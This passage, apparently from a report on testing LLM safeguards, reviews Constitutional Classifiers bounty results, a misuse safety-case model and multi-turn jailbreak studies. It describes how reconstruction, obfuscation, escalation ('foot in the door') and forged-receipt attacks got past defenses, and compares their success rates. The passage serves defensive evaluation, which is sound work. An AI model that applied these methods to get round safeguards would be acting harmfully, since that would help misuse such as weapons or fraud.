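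If testers reuse attacks from the monitor's training data, the monitor may recognize them without having learned what makes them harmful. It will then do much worse on new kinds of attack, but nobody will notice unless the testers kept some attacks out of training. Setting aside random prompts is not enough, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested only on exchanges from people whose work was never used for training.

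If a defense's threshold or other settings are tuned on the test data, the reported result is partly luck, and the defense will usually do worse on new data. Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of two classifiers using the weights that minimized attack success on the test set. This probably mattered little, because equal weights did almost as well for their best combination, and people later attacked the finished system with new prompts.

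Finally, testers may trust a judge that nobody has checked. Sharma and colleagues found that people earned high scores by rewording a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, or by getting very long answers that happened to include many of the items on the judge's list. Many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. FAR.AI's judge had the opposite problem and missed almost a quarter of successful attacks. If Tallis's judge missed as many, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.3 percent even after 300 apparent failures. Checking only the attacks that the judge counted as successful would not reveal these misses, so people also have to grade a sample of the apparent failures.

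### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most thoroughly tested runtime defenses. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, which a language model uses to generate training examples. The 2025 version has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

Sharma and colleagues set out to prevent universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than every harmful answer. They had in mind a non-expert who needs many detailed answers and can't check them.

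Sharma and colleagues recruited testers through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find security flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active. The testers knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. For most of the program, testers could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real novice would get. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but this may be too high because it relies partly on what the testers reported.

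None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When the standard was full detail, no report met it on more than five questions, and no tester met it on more than six across all their reports.

None of the 183 people found a universal jailbreak, after an average of about 26 hours of effort each. That result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.6 percent among similar people who make a similar effort. If 10,000 such people tried, as many as 160 might succeed.

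The tested version was also far too strict for a real product, because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a version, covering only chemical weapons, that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. It blocked over 95 percent of automated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone, but human testers did not attack it. The paper therefore doesn't show that any one system had both thousands of hours of human testing and a low refusal rate.

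### The successor

When Cunningham and colleagues had people attack a version of the two-classifier design with much looser thresholds, the testers found four universal jailbreaks, each of which got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. The earlier system was much stricter, so these findings don't contradict the earlier result, but they show that it was weak evidence about a system people could use.

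Two kinds of attack got past the classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer text and the model reassembles them, so the input classifier may not flag it. In an obfuscation attack, such as the one with the "food flavorings", the model disguises its answer. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. The gap between the two lower scores worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

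The exchange classifier reads the prompt along with the response, so it has the key to a coded answer and can detect when scattered pieces come together as the model begins to write. The table compares this design with the others that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious weakness here means an attack that obtained answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Universal jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
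|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system, with a probe as its first stage | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with grading criteria. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and needed 30 hours to find its one serious weakness.

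The final system has the lowest rate of weaknesses, but a rate based on one discovery is weak evidence of an improvement. At the two-stage system's rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about half the time. At the oldest system's rate, that would still happen about 12 percent of the time. Both probabilities are calculated as if queries were independent, but people build on their earlier attempts.

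The zeros also apply only to people in the reward program. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The clearest gain is in efficiency, as Anthropic says the final system adds about 1 percent more computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than that comparison suggests.

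### From test results to a claim about risk

Even a precise result from these tests would not show whether the model is safe to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use test results to argue that it is. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk in a given setting is acceptable. The main claim in this one is that the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant stays below a threshold. The attackers it considers are novices with less than $30,000, and each attempt takes them at least two weeks.

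The developer gives testers a set of harmful requests and records how many they get answered as they spend more time evading the safeguards. Banning testers would interrupt the search for jailbreaks, so the developer just tells them when they would have been banned and adds to their total the time it would take to get a new account. A separate team of testers measures how long that takes.

The developer then estimates how this lost time changes an attacker's chance of success:

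p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number he would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time he spends evading safeguards to get those answers. The function p_before gives his chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and p_after gives his chance with them. The formula assumes that safeguards delay his answers but don't change them.

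Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and would make 5 requests a day, so the plan takes 20 days without safeguards. If the safeguards add half a day of jailbreaking per answer, it takes 70 days. Suppose also that ten people a year try this, that 40 percent would persist for 20 days but only 5 percent for 70, and that anyone who gets all the answers succeeds. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from 4 a year to 0.5.

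If an attacker instead spends five days finding a universal jailbreak that works on every later request, his plan takes only 25 days, and the defense loses most of its benefit. The developer therefore needs to know how evasion time grows with each request, as well as how long the first jailbreak takes.

To get the uplift, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without its assistant:

uplift = a × D × (chance of success with the guarded assistant − chance without it)

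where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, and the chances are averages over how long attackers are willing to persist. If 0.2 attempts a year would have succeeded anyway, the guarded assistant in the example adds 0.3 successes a year.

The safety case has to support each step of this calculation. The requests must represent what attackers need, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the real service. The testers must be at least as skilled and well-resourced as the novices, and they must want to succeed, so they shouldn't own shares in the developer. If any of these claims is false, the estimate may be too low.

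The estimate can also become outdated, so the hypothetical developer keeps paying testers after release, lets them buy jailbreaks on black markets, and commits to correcting any dangerous rise in risk within a month. In one simulation, a new universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk above the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to guess how many people will try to misuse the model and how long they will persist, and a small test can't correct those guesses. The method is also hard to apply when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm or when the harm follows quickly.

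Tallis would struggle to meet either condition. Its fraudster needs only a few answers and could send the letter the same afternoon, long before a monthly correction. He could also get similar text from his open model, so his chance of success without Tallis's chatbot is already high. The company's test can support its claim about what the chatbot supplies, but not a claim that its monitor reduces fraud.

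## How results change with the threat model

An attacker with more turns, attempts or skill than Tallis assumed might succeed far more often. Several studies have measured how success rates change on the same models, but many varied more than one factor at once, so it can be hard to tell which one mattered.

### Human testers against the defenses of 2024

By 2024, the developers of several defenses were reporting single-digit attack success rates, mainly from tests with automated attacks that had to succeed in a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attacked four of these defenses through a chat interface, with no limit on the number of turns.

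The goals were 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection. One tester had 30 minutes for each request. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another tester tried the request. A success counted only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted it.

The human testers succeeded on 70.4 percent of the goals against CYGNET, a closed defense whose developers had reported that no automated attacks succeeded. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing these two results directly because the setups differed. On the other three defenses, they ran six automated attacks and counted a goal as achieved if any of the six succeeded. The human testers still did better by about 20 to 65 percentage points, even though two of the automated attacks used the model's weights, which the testers could not access.

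The ranking of the defenses also changed. CYGNET withstood automated attacks better than a defense called RR, but the human testers broke CYGNET more often. A provider choosing between the two based on the automated results would have picked the one that was easier for people to break.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from conversation. The testers had more turns than the programs, but they were also skilled people with up to 90 minutes for each goal. About 92 percent of their successful attacks on HarmBench goals used more than one turn, but they were never asked to try with a single message, an experiment that Li, Han and colleagues suggest for later work. They also tested the defended models without a separate filter or guard model, so the results are better evidence about training than about runtime defenses.

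In another of their experiments, skill at manipulating a language model apparently did not fully make up for a lack of expertise in the subject. Testers with no technical background in biosecurity attacked a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. The testers found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers dropped the limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. The testers still had less success on the 43 biology questions than against any of the HarmBench defenses, though they did 25.6 points better than the six automated attacks combined.

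### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

Cisco, which sells security products for AI, published a broader comparison in May 2026. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers. It used 2,006 single prompts on each model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could adapt his messages to the replies. The table gives the attack success rates for eight of the models.

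| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −35 |

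The single-prompt and multi-turn tests rank the models very differently. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better than only three of the 15 models on single prompts, but no model did better than it in the multi-turn test. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did almost equally well on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Opus under multi-turn attack.

The Nova models did better in the multi-turn test, so the two tests must have differed in more than the number of turns allowed. An attacker who may send several messages can stop after the first, which means extra turns alone should not make a competent attacker less successful.

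The single-turn and multi-turn tests used different sets of attacks, though each test gave every model the same set. Cisco's researchers built both sets partly from prompts with high success rates, so neither average describes ordinary misuse. The averages probably also depend heavily on the mix of subjects. In the multi-turn test, success ranged from 3.7 percent for bomb threats to 61.3 percent for murder, though each figure rests on fewer than 80 attacks. The averages for the five attack strategies varied much less, from 20 to 30 percent.

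The tests also used different units, with the single-turn rate measured as a share of prompts and the multi-turn rate as a share of attacks. Conversations contained nearly five attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. The margin of error for GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would be about 4 percentage points if all 466 attacks were independent, but almost 9 if only the 97 conversations were. The order of the eight best models is therefore uncertain, since their rates all lie between 8 and 16 percent.

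It is unclear whether both tests used the same judge. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing records without rechecking them, and they leave the labeling method outside the scope of their study. They aimed to measure the models without runtime filters added by customers, but a provider's own filters may still have acted on some requests. Zhang and colleagues say their own results on closed models may reflect such safeguards as well as the model's training.

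The study is therefore good evidence that a model's rank depends on the test, but it doesn't reliably show how much an attacker gains from extra turns.

The comparison between the two settings of Grok 4.1 Fast is cleaner because the system changed while the attacker's means stayed the same. Turning on reasoning, which makes the model work through a request before it answers, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3 to 43.5 percent with the same attack material. A test of Grok with reasoning on is therefore weak evidence about a product that runs it with reasoning off. Conley and Chang want providers to publish the safety effects of such settings. They tested only one model both ways, so the effect could be smaller or absent in others.

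Cisco has a commercial interest in the study's conclusions. In a blog post about the study, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as runtime guardrails and monitoring, and mentions its own product, Cisco AI Defense. Cisco may be right, but the study didn't test any such product, so it can't show how many of the attacks one would have stopped.

### Conversation or more attempts?

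An attacker who uses several turns usually sends more messages than one who uses a single prompt, so part of the advantage may come from having more chances. A provider needs to know whether the advantage comes from these extra attempts or from the way earlier turns affect later answers. Bans and limits on retries should help against extra attempts, but a monitor has to read the whole conversation to catch the effect of earlier turns.

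*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same prompts. On average, the single-turn versions succeeded 21.0 percent of the time and the multi-turn versions 24.1 percent, a much smaller difference than those in Cisco's study. But results varied widely between models. Of every 12 prompts that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, about five worked only across several turns, one only as a single prompt, and six both ways. With GPT-3.5, every prompt that worked across several turns also worked as a single prompt, and a third of the successful prompts worked only as a single prompt. A provider that tests only one format can therefore miss many successful attacks even if the two averages are close.

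A conversation may also help an attacker find wording that works, even if the attack can then be delivered in a single message. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work that compressed multi-turn attacks into single prompts. A monitor that reads one message at a time receives the whole attack in that case, though it may still fail to detect it.

Sometimes one technique accounts for nearly all of the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-turn ones. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make payments, reports results for six categories of attack at three of its levels. Multi-turn attacks caused 130 unauthorized payments in about 34,900 tries, while single-turn attacks caused 10 in about 36,600, so multi-turn attacks succeeded about 14 times as often. However, 112 of the 130 payments came from one category, in which attackers used forged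 receipts. Without that category, the ratio falls to about two, based on only 18 payments against 9. At another level, more than half of the multi-turn tests ended in a payment on the first turn, without any further conversation.

### Experiments that held the number of turns fixed

In their 2026 systematization of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of how a conversation is organized from the effect of its length. One experiment compared three approaches on the same 100 harmful goals, with a limit of 10 turns and GPT-4o as the judge. The first was a direct request, and the second reworded the same request after each refusal. The third was FITD ("foot in the door"), an automated attack that begins with safe, related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones.

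| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | FITD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request added at most 6 points, while FITD added at least 39. This difference is strong evidence that FITD's effect doesn't come only from sending extra messages within a conversation.

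The experiment is weaker evidence about extra attempts in general. It repeated the requests within one conversation, so the model's input included its earlier refusals. On a real service, the attacker can start a new conversation without those refusals. If each fresh attempt on GPT-4o had an independent 12 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed for 72 percent of goals (1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72), about as many as with FITD. Real attempts would probably do worse because some goals are harder than others, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse.

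A second experiment fixed the number of turns and changed the order of the questions. Before each of 50 harmful requests, the attacker asked a series of auxiliary questions whose harmfulness was labeled in another dataset. Averaged over seven open models, the attack succeeded 89 percent of the time when the questions became steadily more harmful, 77 percent when they stayed at a low level of harm, and 60 percent when they came in random order.

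The rising order tied with the low-level questions on two models and with the random order on a third, although Li and colleagues describe it as the strongest on every model. On ChatGLM, it beat the low-level questions by only four requests out of 50. The clearest difference was on Llama 3, where the rising order reached 82 percent and the low-level questions 46 percent. Judging by the gains in the paper, Llama 3 answered almost none of the harmful requests without preparation. If so, the low-level questions raised the rate from about zero to 46 percent, and the escalation added 36 points. Context seems to matter even without escalation, at least when it is on a related subject.

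They then changed only the pace of escalation, keeping the number of steps and the final level of harm the same. On Llama 3, the success rate at the last step ranged from 20 to 96 percent, depending on the schedule. The least successful schedule used 625 queries and the most successful only 130. An attack can therefore use many queries and still have little success, but successful attacks also stop early, so the low count is partly a result of success.

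Extra attempts and better-organized conversations can both make the same attack more successful. ActorAttack pursues a goal through several parallel lines of questioning. Increasing the number of lines from one to five raised success, with diminishing returns, as one would expect from extra attempts. Removing the reasoning that links the questions within each line reduced success substantially, and Li and colleagues attribute more of the attack's effect to this reasoning than to the number of lines.

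They also compared three versions of X-Teaming, each with the same seven-turn limit and number of retries. On four models, attack success was 20 to 28 points higher when a language model planner chose its approach based on the conversation so far than when the attack followed a fixed plan. The planner could also choose from several plans, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting to the conversation.

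### Smaller budgets and stricter judges

Zhang and colleagues varied the budget and the judge separately for five multi-turn attacks, using 159 HarmBench goals. With the large budget, each attack ran as its inventors configured it and could exchange up to 50 messages with the target. The small budget allowed 10 messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The table shows the success rates against GPT-5, first as scored by each attack's own judge and then when three judges had to agree.

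| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

In the original figures, Chain of Attack was the strongest attack and Crescendo the weakest. With the small budget and three judges, X-Teaming ranked first, Crescendo second and FITD last. A provider that used the original figures to choose attacks for its own tests might have left out Crescendo.

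The smaller budget lowered Chain of Attack's success rate by 35 points but made almost no difference to Crescendo's. Zhang and colleagues relate this to how the attacks search. Chain of Attack can backtrack repeatedly, ActorBreaker can switch to a different line of questioning, and X-Teaming can restart with a new strategy, so all three rely on many tries. Their published success rates therefore depend partly on how long the researchers let them run.

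The stricter judging lowered FITD's score even more, by 59 points. In their FITD experiment, Li and colleagues used one judge for all three attackers, so a lenient judge would not automatically favor FITD. But if that judge gave too much credit for partial help on sensitive subjects, FITD could benefit more than an attacker who mostly received refusals. Requiring agreement, on the other hand, can reject real successes, so the lowest figure in the table isn't necessarily the most accurate.

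Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo and swapped in parts from other attacks. Changing the part that writes the next message had the largest effect. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message after reading the earlier replies, which suggests that responding to the target's replies helps. In another test, rerunning Crescendo's message writer with the same broad strategy but different random choices eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's collection of distinct strategies. An attacker can therefore gain both from interacting with the target within a run and from making more runs.

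A test that separated the two properly would give both attackers the same total number of messages and let the single-message attacker start a new conversation for each one. None of these experiments did so. Tallis could run this test with its budget of 2,000 turns per campaign. One attacker would hold 100 conversations of 20 turns, and the other would send 2,000 separate messages, each in a new conversation. Both would have the same goals, accounts and judge. If the first attacker succeeded much more often, Tallis would have good reason to improve its monitoring of whole conversations. If both did about equally well, limits on attempts and new accounts might help more.

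### Which comparisons are like for like

Results also change when an expert rather than a random search selects the attacks, when attackers redesign their methods for a particular defense, or when the monitor reads an account's history instead of a single message. In the table below, a comparison is like for like if the goals and the target stayed the same and only one other thing changed, which can be the judge.

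| Comparison | What changed | Effect on attack success | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Han and colleagues: human testers or six automated attacks | Turns, time, access, and people instead of programs | Up by about 20 to 65 points with people | No |
| Conley and Chang: single-turn or multi-turn | Turns, attacks and unit of count; possibly the judge | From 35 points lower to 55 points higher with multi-turn attacks | No |
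| Conley and Chang: Grok with reasoning off or on | A setting of the model, not the attacker's means | Multi-turn success down from 88.3% to 43.5% | Yes, but for one model only |
| *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*: same prompts in two formats | Turns, and therefore the number of messages | Up from 21.0% to 24.1% | Nearly |
| Li and colleagues: repeated request or FITD | Content of the conversation, with the same turn limit | Up by 35 to 59 points | Yes within one conversation; fresh restarts not tested |
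| Li and colleagues: low-level or rising questions | Order and level of the questions, with the same number of turns | From no change to 36 points higher | Yes |
| Li and colleagues: fixed plan or language-model planner | Adaptation and the number of available plans | Up by 20 to 28 points | Partly |
| Zhang and colleagues: large or small budget, against GPT-5 | Messages, retries and restarts | From almost no change to 35 points lower | Yes, for the budget as a whole |
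| Zhang and colleagues: own judge or three judges, against GPT-5 | The judge, with the same answers | Down by 5 to 60 points | Yes |
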